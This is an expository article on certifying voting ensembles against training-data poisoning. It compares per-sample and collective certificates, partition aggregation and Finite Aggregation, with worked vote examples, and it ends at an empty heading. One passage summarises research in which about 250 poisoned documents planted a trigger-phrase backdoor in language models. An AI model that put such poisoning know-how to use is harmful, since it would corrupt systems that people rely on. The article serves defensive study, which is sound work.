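# Certified robustness of voting ensembles: attackers who choose once and attackers who choose anew for each prediction

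## Voting ensembles, poisoned training data and what a certificate says

A voting ensemble is a set of machine-learning models, called base models, that each classify the same input and decide the answer by majority vote. Statisticians have long used such ensembles to make predictions more accurate, and security researchers use them to protect predictions against tampering with the training data. If each base model trains on its own part of the data, an attacker who tampers with a few training examples can affect only a few votes and cannot change a prediction that has enough votes. Anyone who has counted the votes can prove this. The proof is called a certificate, and the number of training examples it allows the attacker to insert or delete is called the budget.

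How much a certificate can guarantee depends partly on whether the attacker must choose one manipulation of the training data for all predictions or may choose the best one for each. Proofs for both cases start from the same ensemble and the same rules for what the attacker can do to the data.

### Poisoned training data

Tampering with training data is usually called poisoning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) apply the word to any attack during training, including attacks on the source code. Certificates for voting ensembles concern the narrower case in which the attacker inserts, deletes or changes training examples.

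Some attackers poison training data to make the model less accurate overall. An early attack on spam filters added spam messages full of words from ordinary mail to the training data, which made the filter flag more legitimate messages as spam. Other attackers want the model to misclassify a few chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, the model learns to misclassify any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally on other inputs.

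Most defenses against poisoning work against the attacks their designers had in mind, but stronger attacks tailored to a defense often break it. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) describes this as a cat-and-mouse game and offers certificates as the way to end it, because a proof that covers every possible manipulation within a budget holds whichever attack comes next.

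### One bad example, one vote

Jia and colleagues explain the basic idea with three base models and one poisoned example. Only one model trains on the poisoned example. The other two vote for the right class, so the ensemble is right by two votes to one.

Their ensembles draw a random subsample of the data for each base model, so the same example can appear in several subsamples, and their certificates hold only with a stated level of confidence. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, cut the training data into parts that do not overlap and train one base model on each. Inserting or deleting an example then alters only one part and the base model trained on it, so at most one vote changes on any test input. By contrast, a common recommendation for accuracy in ordinary ensembles is to train each base model on a random half of the data, which would let one bad example affect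 about half of the votes. In April 2026, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, called partitioning the state of the art among certifiable defenses against general poisoning.

Splitting the training data into more parts gives the attacker more votes to overturn, but it leaves each base model with less data, which lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi measured an average base-model accuracy of 56% with 50 parts, 35% with 250 and 23% with 1,000. Voting recovered some of the loss, and the ensembles reached 70%, 56% and 45%. Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, shrank the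 base models as their number grew, and trained 16 of them on reduced-resolution ImageNet photographs in 2.9 hours, against 5.3 hours for a single large model. Prediction was slower, taking 119 seconds for 50,000 images against 15 for the single model.

The defender must assign each example to a part using only the example itself. If the defender dealt the examples out in order, an attacker who inserted one at the top of the list would push every later example along by one place. That single insertion would change every part and could affect every vote, which would break the proof. Levine and Feizi instead use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number, and take the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. For images, their hash is the sum of the pixel values, so with 50 parts, an image whose pixels sum to 100,007 goes into part 7, regardless of the dataset's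 size, order or other contents. An attacker who knows the hash can aim a new example at any part, but the proof still holds because it already assumes that the attacker aims as well as possible.

The rest of the training procedure must also keep the parts separate. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part before training and fix the random seeds, so that a base model depends only on the contents of its part. They also found that the training recipe they had adopted rescaled images with constants computed from the entire training set, which could have let one bad example affect every base model. They recomputed the constants for each part. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* that without fixed seeds, two training runs on identical data may yield different predictions even with no attacker present, so a guarantee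 that the prediction stays the same has no clear meaning.

### A statement about every dataset within the budget

Write $D$ for the training set and $F_D(x)$ for the ensemble's prediction on a test input $x$ after training on $D$. A certificate with budget $r$ for this prediction is a proof that

$$F_{D'}(x) = F_D(x) \quad \text{for every dataset } D' \text{ with } |(D \setminus D') \cup (D' \setminus D)| \le r.$$

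The expression between the bars counts the examples that are in one dataset but not the other, which is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns $D$ into $D'$. The guarantee covers every such $D'$, and because the attacker may insert any example at all, there are far too many of these datasets to train on. The proof instead uses the votes of the ensemble that the defender already has, and the resulting number depends on the vote margin, which is the winning class's lead over its strongest rival.

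The dataset $D$ need not be clean, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) stress in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. Distance between datasets is symmetric, so if an attacker has already made at most $r$ insertions and deletions, the clean dataset lies within $r$ of the poisoned one and the certificate covers it. The ensemble's prediction is then the same as it would have been on clean data.

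A certificate guarantees only that the prediction does not change, so a wrong prediction can be certified too. Chen and colleagues report results for an ensemble of 20 base models on a two-class banking dataset with 10,000 test points. With a budget of one, 9,599 predictions provably could not change, and 7,788 of those were correct. The other 1,811 were mistakes that no attacker within the budget could alter. Only the count of correct predictions requires labels for the test points.

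### Counting the budget

When the parts don't overlap, inserting or deleting a training example affects at most one part. Changing an example can affect two, because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting the new one, and the two versions may hash to different parts. For example, altering a few pixels in a photograph can change its pixel sum and move it from part 7 to part 31, so the base models for both parts train on altered data. Chen and colleagues show that the number of parts an attacker can affect is at most the number of insertions, plus the number of deletions, plus twice the number of changes.

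Papers count changes to the training data differently, which matters when comparing their results. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 1,200 parts and certified at least half of the test images against 448 insertions or deletions. That equals 224 changed examples, because changing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion. Wang and Feizi count the same way, but Jia and colleagues count a changed example as one. When they report a result for 100 poisoned examples, it allows for 100 changes, which would count as 200 under the other convention.

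Attackers who can alter only the labels, and not the images or texts, are easier to defend against. The defender can assign each example to a part without using its label, so flipping the label leaves the example in the same part and affects only that part. The assignment can also depend on the other examples. Levine and Feizi sort the unlabeled images and deal them out in order, which gives parts of equal size. This works because the attacker cannot insert anything to disturb the order.

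All these budgets are absolute numbers of examples, and there is evidence that attackers do not need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, even when the dataset is large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor took hold at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These were single models with no voting defense, so the figure does not measure what an ensemble can withstand. It does suggest that a certificate for a few hundred examples would be worth having even on a very large dataset, and that a tolerance of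 "0.1% of the data" may be stronger than it sounds.

### Full control of a base model

We have covered which base models a bad example can reach, but a certificate also needs an assumption about how a base model behaves once its part of the training data has changed. That behavior depends on the architecture, the training algorithm and the example, so nobody can predict it in general, and the standard certificates assume the worst. In the formulation of Chen and colleagues, the attacker fully controls a base model as soon as its training data has changed at all, and can choose its vote separately for each test input. Ghitu and Wicker make the same assumption about language models, where a vote is a choice of the next word or word fragment.

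The certificate holds for any kind of base model, however fragile, because the proof doesn't depend on how the model works. It is also pessimistic. With CIFAR-10 in 50 parts, each base model trains on about 1,000 images, and the proof assumes that a single inserted image gives the attacker full control of the model. Under this assumption, an attacker can control one more base model with each insertion, so with $k$ base models no certificate can cover a budget above $k/2$ insertions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call guarantees of this kind overly conservative, and obtain larger ones for label flips by working out how many flips each base model can withstand.

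### One dataset behind every prediction

Other attacks alter the input at test time rather than the training data, for instance by changing the pixels of a photograph until a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker usually chooses a new alteration for each input, and altering one input has no effect on the others, so it is natural to certify each prediction separately.

A poisoning attacker, by contrast, must settle on one corrupted dataset. The base models train on it once and then produce every prediction. Suppose the attacker can corrupt at most two parts of the training data. If one prediction can be changed only by corrupting parts 3 and 8, and another only by corrupting parts 5 and 9, the attacker has to choose between them. Chen and colleagues call poisoning "naturally global" for this reason. Most certificates against poisoning nevertheless treat predictions one at a time. The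 practice carried over when Levine and Feizi adapted their method from a defense against test-time attacks, where treating predictions separately is appropriate.

Backdoor attacks belong to both families, because the attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger to a test input. Wang and Feizi note that partitioning also protects against these attacks if the trigger would fail against models trained on unpoisoned data. The certificate applies to the input with the trigger added, and limits how much poisoning can change the prediction for that input.

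### Certified fraction and certified accuracy

A per-sample certificate is a proof that one prediction cannot change within the budget. Researchers use two numbers to describe a whole test set. The certified fraction is the share of test points that the ensemble classifies correctly and that have such a certificate. Certified accuracy, as used from here on, is the proven lowest accuracy on the test set under any single manipulation within the budget.

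*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) uses two test points to show how much certified fraction and certified accuracy can differ. If the attacker's budget is enough to flip either prediction but not both, the certified fraction is 0% and the certified accuracy is 50%.

Four base models are enough to produce such a case. Suppose the question is yes or no, ties go to "yes", and "yes" is correct for both test points. Base models A and B vote "yes" on the first point and "no" on the second, while C and D do the reverse. Both points end in a tie, so the ensemble gets both right. An attacker with a budget of one can take over A and make the first vote 3–1 for "no", but the second prediction stays correct because A was already voting "no" there. Taking over C instead makes the second prediction wrong and leaves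 the first correct. Neither point can have a per-sample certificate, yet at least one of the two predictions is correct under any attack within the budget. The certified fraction can never exceed the fraction of predictions that stay correct under the worst single attack, because every certified prediction stays correct under every attack within the budget.

Papers use "certified accuracy" for two different quantities. Levine and Feizi use it for the certified fraction, though they add that they let the attacker use the budget separately on each test sample. The 91.1% "certified accuracy" that Jia and colleagues report for MNIST is also a certified fraction. Wang and colleagues introduced the term "certified fraction" to end the confusion. Chen and colleagues define certified accuracy as the worst case under one attack, but their results tables use the same abbreviation for the per-sample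 count, and give both as numbers of test points instead of percentages. When a paper offers no clear definition, readers can tell which quantity it reports from how it was computed. If the researchers certified each test point by itself and counted the successes, the result is a certified fraction.

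## Deciding whether the attacker chooses once or anew for each prediction

In the four-model example, the attacker could make either prediction wrong, but not both. This guarantee is enough for someone who only needs half of the answers to be right, but it doesn't protect someone who depends on the first prediction. Which certificate to compute depends on what the attacker wants and on who will rely on the predictions.

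### Two ways to add up the damage

Take test points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and consider every dataset $D'$ within the budget. Let $c_i(D')$ be 1 if training on $D'$ instead of $D$ changes the prediction on $x_i$, and 0 if it does not. There are two ways to total the damage:

$$L_{\text{each}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{D'} c_i(D') \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{\text{once}} = \max_{D'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(D').$$

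In $L_{\text{each}}$ the maximum is inside the sum, so the attacker picks a new dataset for every test point, and the total is the number of predictions that are vulnerable on their own. In $L_{\text{once}}$ the maximum is outside the sum, so the attacker picks one dataset for all test points, and the total is the largest number of predictions that can change together. Counting per-sample certificates can prove at best that $N - L_{\text{each}}$ predictions survive an attack, while a collective certificate can prove at best that $N - L_{\text{once}}$ do.

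$L_{\text{once}}$ never exceeds $L_{\text{each}}$. To see why, fix any dataset $D'$ within the budget. At each test point, $c_i(D')$ is no larger than the maximum of $c_i$ over all the datasets, because $D'$ is one of them. Adding up over the test points gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i(D') \le L_{\text{each}}.$$

This holds for every $D'$, so it holds for the most damaging one, whose sum is $L_{\text{once}}$. The proof doesn't depend on voting or on how the models work. We can compare accuracies instead of changed predictions by restricting both sums to the test points that the ensemble originally classifies correctly.

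The two totals are equal exactly when a single dataset changes every prediction that any dataset can change. If the most damaging dataset missed even one vulnerable prediction, its sum would be less than $L_{\text{each}}$. The totals are always equal for a test set of one point, so Chen and colleagues can treat the per-sample certificate as a special case of their collective one. They are also equal when the budget is too small to change any prediction, or large enough to change all of them at once. Between those extremes they can differ. Ghitu and Wicker note that a collective certificate for a set of prompts is strictly stronger when the attacker cannot poison all of them simultaneously within the budget. Only the prompts that are vulnerable on their own matter for this comparison, however.

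The totals are also either both zero or both positive, because a single dataset that changes any prediction makes $L_{\text{once}}$ at least one. A user who cannot tolerate even one changed prediction therefore gains nothing from a collective certificate.

### Three base models and three photographs

The smallest example with an odd number of base models comes from a 2025 Imperial College London thesis. Ooi, in *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning*, has three base models classify three photographs as cat or dog. Suppose that all three photographs show cats and that each base model gets a different one wrong:

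| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | dog | cat | cat |
| Model B | cat | dog | cat |
| Model C | cat | cat | dog |
| Ensemble | cat, 2–1 | cat, 2–1 | cat, 2–1 |

Suppose the attacker can corrupt one base model. Taking over B or C changes the prediction for photo 1 to "dog", taking over A or C does the same for photo 2, and taking over A or B does the same for photo 3. An attacker who chooses anew for each prediction can change all three, so $L_{\text{each}}$ is 3 and the per-sample count certifies none of them. But an attacker who chooses once and takes over A changes only the predictions for photos 2 and 3, because A was already voting "dog" on photo 1. Taking over B leaves the prediction for photo 2 unchanged, and taking over C leaves the prediction for photo 3 unchanged. $L_{\text{once}}$ is therefore 2, and the collective certificate guarantees one correct prediction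 out of three, or 33%.

When the attacker corrupts two base models, both methods give the same result. If the attacker takes over A and B, photo 1 loses B's vote, photo 2 loses A's vote and photo 3 loses both. All three predictions are then wrong, and neither method certifies any of them.

With three base models, two classes and a budget of one, making the attacker choose once saves at most one prediction in three. With two classes, the winning class has at least half of the votes. If the attacker picks a base model at random, then for any prediction that a single vote can overturn, there is at least a one-half chance that the model supports the winner and that taking it over changes the prediction. A random choice therefore overturns at least half of these vulnerable predictions on average, and the best choice does at least as well. With three base models, two support the winner in each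 vulnerable prediction, so the attacker can overturn at least two thirds of them.

A collective certificate can therefore save at most half of the predictions that lack a per-sample certificate at a budget of one. By the same reasoning, an attacker with a budget of $r$ can be sure of changing only one in $2^r$ of the vulnerable predictions, so a collective certificate might save up to three quarters of them at a budget of two and seven eighths at a budget of three. The actual gain depends on how the votes are distributed. These limits do not apply with more than two classes, because the winner may have fewer than half of the votes.

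### Why vote margins are not enough

Vote margins are enough to count per-sample certificates, but not to prove a better collective result. In the example, each prediction wins by two votes to one. The margins would be the same if A and B voted "cat" on every photograph and C always voted "dog", but an attacker could then change all three predictions at once by taking over A. Someone who sees only the margins cannot tell these two ensembles apart and has to assume the worse one. A defender who may want a collective certificate later should keep each base model's vote on each test point.

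Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, found the same obstacle in attacks at test time. They study models that make many predictions from one input, for example by labeling every pixel of an image, so an attacker has to attack all the predictions with the same alteration. Suppose each prediction is certified within a radius, the distance the input can move before the guarantee ends. An input moved by the attacker's full allowance lies outside every radius smaller than that allowance, so combining the individual certificates gives the same result as counting the ones that still hold. Improving on that count requires knowing which parts of the input each prediction depends on, just as a voting ensemble's collective certificate requires knowing which base models each prediction depends on.

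Even a collective certificate, which assumes the attacker chooses once which base models to corrupt, gives the attacker more freedom than a real one would have. Under the usual assumption of full control, a corrupted base model can cast whichever vote does the most damage on each test point. In reality, all of a corrupted model's votes come from a single training run on one corrupted part of the data. Poison that makes A vote "dog" on photo 2 may leave its vote on photo 3 unchanged.

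Conflicts of this second type are easier to see in graphs. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) considers classifiers that label every node of a network from its connections. An attacker may have to add a connection to change some nodes' labels but leave it out to change others. A voting ensemble's certificate ignores any such conflict inside a base model if it assumes the attacker fully controls the base models it corrupts. Such a certificate gains only from the limit on how many base models the attacker can corrupt.

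### What each certificate gives against each goal

A certificate is sound for an attack goal if no attacker within the budget can do more than the certified amount of damage. It is tight if an attacker with the assumed powers could do exactly that much damage, so nobody could prove a better bound from the same votes. The table applies both standards under the full-control assumption.

| Attacker's goal | Per-sample certificates | Collective certificate | What the user learns |
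|---|---|---|---|
| Change one chosen prediction | Sound and tight | The same, if computed for that point alone | Whether this prediction is safe within the budget |
| Change any member of a group | Sound and tight; every member needs one | Sound and tight | Whether the whole group is safe |
| Change as many members of a group as possible | Sound, often loose | Sound and tight, if computed for that group | How many predictions survive, but not which |
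| Change every member of a group | Sound, often loose | Sound and tight, if computed for that group | Whether at least one prediction survives |
| Lower the accuracy on a test set | Sound, often loose | Sound and tight, if it counts only correct predictions | The lowest possible accuracy on that test set |
| Cause errors with a backdoor trigger | Sound against the poisoning, for the input as received | Sound against the poisoning, for inputs that already carry the trigger | Whether poisoning changed the answers, but not whether the trigger did |

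Researchers use the word "targeted" for attacks with different goals. Ooi calls an attack targeted if it lowers performance on a chosen subset of the test data, such as one class of images. Ghitu and Wicker use the word for attacks that aim at a specific harmful output. Others use it for attacks on one known test point, which is the goal of instance-targeted poisoning.

### One chosen victim

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, define the single-victim attack as one in which the attacker first learns the test point and its correct label, and then changes up to a fixed number of training examples. The learner trains on the changed data and classifies the test point. For each test point, Gao and colleagues take the worst case over all the datasets the attacker could produce, and then average over test points. The worst case is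 inside the average, as it is in $L_{\text{each}}$, so per-sample certificates fit this attacker exactly.

If an attacker targets a single test point, chosen at random, then $L_{\text{each}}/N$ is the probability that this point is vulnerable. This probability is 100% in the photograph example because the attacker can change whichever photograph matters. The owner of photo 1 would therefore be wrong to read the collective result of 33% as a one-in-three chance of being safe.

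Ooi objects that per-sample analysis lets the attacker choose which models to poison after seeing each prediction. The objection is correct for a batch of predictions, because real attackers must choose before anyone evaluates the ensemble. But an attacker with a single victim doesn't need to see the prediction first. In the sequence that Gao and colleagues describe, the attacker only needs to know the victim before training starts.

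### Groups and overall accuracy

An attacker targeting a group of predictions may need to change any one of them, as many as possible, or all of them. In the photograph example, a budget of one is enough to change any one prediction, or even two, but changing all three takes a budget of two. Per-sample certificates cannot show this difference, because at a budget of one all three predictions lack a certificate. An attacker who has to change every answer in a conversation has the hardest of these goals, and a collective certificate shows the most robustness against it.

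To guarantee predictions for a particular group of people, the defender has to compute a collective certificate for that group. If a certificate for 10,000 test points guarantees that 9,500 predictions will stay the same, all the predictions for a group of 100 people could still be among the 500 that may change. With per-sample certificates, anyone can pick out a group afterwards and count how many of its members' predictions are certified.

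An attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy makes one choice for the whole test set. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this attack as a game. The attacker adds poisoned examples to a clean training set, the victim trains one model on the combined data, and the model's error rate is measured on fresh test data. Assuming a separate worst case for each test point therefore overstates the threat.

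The damage from such an attack varies widely with the data. Suya and colleagues attacked undefended linear classifiers by adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training set. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, by about 9 on Dogfish (a set of dog and fish photographs), and by over 30 on Enron e-mails. These figures come from the best attacks the researchers tried, so a stronger attack might do more damage. A collective certificate instead proves a limit on how far accuracy on a given test set can fall under any attack within the budget.

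To measure accuracy, the collective calculation should count changes only to predictions that were initially correct. If it counts every changed prediction, the worst attack it finds may use part of its budget on answers that were already wrong. Subtracting those changes from the accuracy would make the ensemble look weaker than it is.

### Backdoor triggers

The attacker in a backdoor attack makes one kind of choice once and another kind repeatedly. Let $V(x_i)$ be the set of altered versions of $x_i$ that the attacker could submit. In a slightly simplified form, Ooi's formula for the attacker's goal is

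$$\max_{D'} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{x^* \in V(x_i)} \; \mathbf{1}\!\left[F_{D'}(x^*) \text{ is wrong}\right],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. The attacker chooses the dataset once, outside the sum, but chooses the altered input anew for each test point, inside it.

A collective certificate for clean test inputs covers only the attacker's choice of training dataset. The base models may vote quite differently when the trigger is present, and the defender usually does not know the trigger in advance. A per-sample certificate is more useful here because the defender can compute it when an input arrives, with any trigger already in place. It still does not protect against a trigger that would also cause cleanly trained models to misclassify the input.

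Full protection therefore needs a guarantee against changes to the input as well. Ooi states the backdoor goal but does not analyze it, on the grounds that voting ensembles alone cannot fully deal with it. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems. Certification against them is a separate line of research that includes *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026).

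### Is per-sample analysis narrow?

According to Ooi's introduction, assuming a fresh choice for each prediction restricts per-sample analysis to "a narrow class of poisoning adversarial goals". This is mistaken if it means that the certificates fail against other goals. A per-sample certificate covers every dataset within the budget, no matter which one the attacker picks or why. Certified predictions therefore stay the same whether the attack is aimed at one person, a group or overall accuracy. An attacker also can't force one specific wrong answer, because the certificate rules out every change to the prediction.

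The claim is easier to defend if it is about tightness. Among attackers who try to change as many predictions as they can, only one with a single victim is sure to match the per-sample count exactly. For larger sets of victims, the count is often too pessimistic, as Ooi's example shows. Single-victim attacks still matter. Suya and colleagues study attacks on overall accuracy, but they write that many realistic goals are better described as attacks on a known instance or a defined subpopulation. An attacker who wants one malicious file to pass a filter has little reason to lower the filter's accuracy on everything else, and doing so might reveal the attack.

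Collective certificates are limited too, because they give the number of surviving predictions without identifying them. In the photograph example, one prediction always survives, but which one depends on the base model the attacker takes over, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular photograph.

A defender can publish both per-sample and collective certificates. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 predictions have per-sample certificates and that a collective certificate guarantees that at least 7,000 survive any one attack within the budget. The 6,000 survive every such attack, and so do at least 1,000 of the other 4,000, though which ones survive may depend on the attack. A user can look up whether a given prediction is among the 6,000, but the collective certificate doesn't guarantee that any particular one of the other 4,000 will survive.

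### One threat model or two?

Researchers disagree about whether the two certificates concern different attacks. Chen and colleagues describe a sample-wise attack, which aims to change the prediction for one target, and a global poisoning attack, which aims to change as many predictions as possible. Both attackers can insert, delete and modify the same numbers of training examples, and only their objectives differ. They describe the global attack as more harmful. They also consider it more general, because an attack on one target is a global attack on a test set of size one.

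In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view, writing that "sample-wise and collective certification are under the same threat model". Their classifier, LeFCert, learns each class from a handful of labeled examples and a short text description, and the attacker may alter a fixed number of the examples. The per-sample certificate finds the worst division of this budget among the classes separately for each test input, while the collective certificate finds a single worst division for all the inputs together. Lai and colleagues argue that a real attacker has only one budget to divide, a constraint that per-sample certification cannot express.

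The disagreement is partly about whether a threat model includes the attacker's goal. The two attackers have the same powers, so they count as separate threat models only if the definition includes goals. Lai and colleagues first describe an attacker who manipulates the prediction for a test sample, then say that a realistic attacker tries to disrupt as many predictions as possible. If the attacker has that second goal, their argument is right, and the per-sample count is a looser estimate of what the collective certificate measures. If the attacker wants one victim, the per-sample certificate is already exact, and the collective number measures something else. Schuchardt and colleagues combine the two positions in their work on graphs. They distinguish local attacks on one node from global attacks on many, and call the count of single-node certificates a valid but naive certificate against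 global attacks.

This affects how to read published comparisons. Lai and colleagues report 94% certified accuracy for the collective version of LeFCert on CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, when the attacker can alter four examples. They compare this with 37% for FCert, an earlier method that certifies test points one at a time. LeFCert also uses text descriptions, which FCert does not, so the comparison changes both the classifier and the meaning of the certificate. The two figures alone are not enough to tell how much each change contributed. Lai and colleagues also calculate certified accuracy with the formula for the certified fraction, which does not describe a collective result. A fair comparison would apply both certificates to the same classifier and the same votes. Any difference would then come from the analysis, because the ensemble would be no harder to attack.

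### A procedure for choosing

1. Find out who relies on the predictions. If people act on single answers, such as a diagnosis or a decision about a loan, compute a per-sample certificate for each answer and report it with the answer. A collective certificate cannot replace it.

2. If only the number of surviving predictions matters, decide exactly which predictions count. Compute the collective certificate for that set, whether it is a subgroup or a whole test set. For a guarantee about accuracy, count only the predictions that are correct before any attack. The result covers those inputs and no others.

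3. Check that all of these predictions come from one training run. If the ensemble retrains partway through, the attacker may get another chance to choose, and a certificate for a single corrupted dataset no longer covers the whole set.

4. Check whether the attacker can also change the inputs. If so, compute a per-sample certificate for each input as it arrives, and look for a separate guarantee against changes to the input.

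5. If the attacker's goal is unclear, or the collective calculation takes too long, count the per-sample certificates. Because $L_{\text{once}}$ never exceeds $L_{\text{each}}$, this can understate how many predictions survive but cannot overstate it. A compromise is to split the test set into batches, as Chen and colleagues do, and add up the worst case for each batch. This lets the attacker choose anew for every batch, so the total remains a safe estimate and is never worse than the per-sample count.

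## Computing the certificate for a single prediction

When the parts of the training data don't overlap, anyone with the vote counts can work out a per-sample certificate by hand. Later methods certify larger budgets, either by training more base models or by using more of each model's output. Random bagging uses a statistical estimate, so its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

### Half the vote margin

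Levine and Feizi call their method Deep Partition Aggregation. Let $n_c$ be the number of base models that vote for class $c$ on a given test input, and suppose that $c$ wins. An attacker who inserts or deletes $r$ examples alters at most $r$ parts, and so can change at most $r$ base models' votes. The most damaging change is a switch from $c$ to a rival class, which shrinks the margin between them by two because $c$ loses a vote and the rival gains one.

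After $r$ captures, the winner still has at least $n_c - r$ votes, and no rival $c'$ has more than $n_{c'} + r$. The prediction therefore survives if

$$n_c - r \;\ge\; n_{c'} + r + \mathbf{1}[c' < c] \quad \text{for every rival } c'.$$

The last term handles ties. Levine and Feizi number the classes and award a tie to the lower number, so the term is 1 for a rival that would win a tie and 0 for any other. Solving for $r$ gives the certified budget:

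$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose 50 base models cast 30, 12 and 8 votes for three classes. If the winner would also win a tie, the margin is 18 and the certified budget is 9. Nine captures bring the vote to 21–21, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but a tenth makes it 20–22. If the runner-up would win a tie, the margin is effectively 17. Half of that is 8.5, which rounds down to a budget of 8. The ninth capture now changes the prediction because it creates a tie.

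The formula is exact if a captured base model can vote however the attacker likes. An attacker who has used up the certified budget can then change the prediction by aiming one more example at a part whose base model supports the winner. Even a unanimous vote of 50 base models gives a certified budget of only 25, or 24 if a rival would win a tie.

### Choosing the number of parts

More parts raise this ceiling but weaken the base models. Levine and Feizi report the median budget, at which the certified fraction falls to 50%. On CIFAR-10, the median was 9 insertions or deletions with 50 parts and 5 with 250. With 1,000 parts there was no median, because the ensemble classified fewer than half of the images correctly even without an attack. On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes and about 39,000 training images, the median was 20 with 50 parts and 4 with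 100. On MNIST, where a few dozen digits are enough to train a useful model, the median rose from 448 with 1,200 parts to 509 with 3,000.

The median understates the value of extra parts against large attacks. Wang and colleagues measured a certified fraction of 13.6% on CIFAR-10 with 250 parts at a budget of 50, which is twice the largest budget that can be certified with 50 parts.

Each example trains only one base model, so adding parts doesn't increase the total amount of training data. But each training run takes some time to start, so ensembles with more parts take longer to train. Based on Levine and Feizi's times per model, training the CIFAR-10 ensembles on one graphics processor took about 75 minutes with 50 parts, 2.4 hours with 250 and 5 hours with 1,000. The MNIST ensembles took 6.6 hours with 1,200 parts and 13.5 hours with 3,000. The base models train independently, so a defender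 with several processors can divide the work.

If the attacker can only flip labels, splitting the data reduces accuracy much less. The images are trustworthy, so every base model can learn visual features from all of them and needs its own part only for the labels. Levine and Feizi kept 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way with 1,000 parts, and the median certificate rose to 392 label flips. In an extreme case, they separated the digits 1 and 7 with 13,007 base models that each received a single label. The unlabeled images fell into two clusters, and each base model used its one label to identify which cluster was which digit. The ensemble was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the labels.

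### Reusing each example in several base models

Deep Partition Aggregation lets the attacker pick off the winner's supporters one at a time. With Finite Aggregation, Wang and colleagues make the attacker capture base models in fixed groups, some of whose members may already vote against the winner. The method has three steps:

1. A hash function splits the training set into $kd$ small parts, $d$ times as many as the $k$ parts of the original method.
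2. A second fixed rule sends each small part to $d$ of the $kd$ base models. Each base model receives $d$ small parts, so it trains on about $1/k$ of the data, as before.
3. All $kd$ base models vote.

A poisoned example now reaches $d$ base models out of $kd$, which is the same share of the votes as one in $k$. The defender knows which $d$ models each small part reaches and how they voted, and can therefore work out how much damage poisoning that part could do. For a rival $c'$, a captured model costs the winner two votes of margin if it was voting for the winner, one if it was voting for a third class, and none if it was already voting for $c'$. Let $M(j)$ be the set of base models that train on small part $j$, and $f_i$ the vote of base model $i$. The largest possible loss from poisoning part $j$ is

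$$\ell_j(c') = \sum_{i \in M(j)} \left(1 + \mathbf{1}[f_i = c] - \mathbf{1}[f_i = c']\right).$$

To certify a budget of $r$, the defender checks for every rival $c'$ that the $r$ largest of these losses add up to at most $n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbf{1}[c' < c]$.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with six base models, of which three vote "cat" and one each "dog", "deer" and "bird". Under the original method, one poisoned example can switch a "cat" vote to "dog" and produce a 2–2 tie. Finite Aggregation with $d = 2$ has twelve base models, which here vote in the same proportions (six, two, two and two). Each small part feeds two neighboring base models, and no two neighbors both vote "cat". One poisoned example can therefore remove at most one "cat" vote while adding two for "dog", so "cat" still wins 5–4.

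The gain could be larger for the 30–12–8 prediction. With $d = 25$ there would be 1,250 base models, and the same proportions would give 750, 300 and 200 votes. If each small part reached 15 base models voting for the winner, 6 for the runner-up and 4 for the third class, poisoning one part would reduce the margin by at most 34 votes instead of 50. The margin would be 450, so the certified budget would rise from 9 to 13.

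Real groups are less evenly mixed, and the attacker can pick the worst ones. Wang and colleagues compared the new and old counting methods on the same base models. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, the new method raised the certified budget for 38% of test images, by an average of 1.2 examples. On MNIST with $k = 1{,}200$, it raised the budget for 58% of test images, by an average of 18 examples.

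Training takes $d$ times as much computation, because there are $d$ times as many base models and each is trained on as much data as before. For MNIST with $d = 32$, there are 38,400 base models. Levine and Feizi measured 20 seconds per model, so training all of them would take almost nine days on one processor.

### When the same base model counts twice

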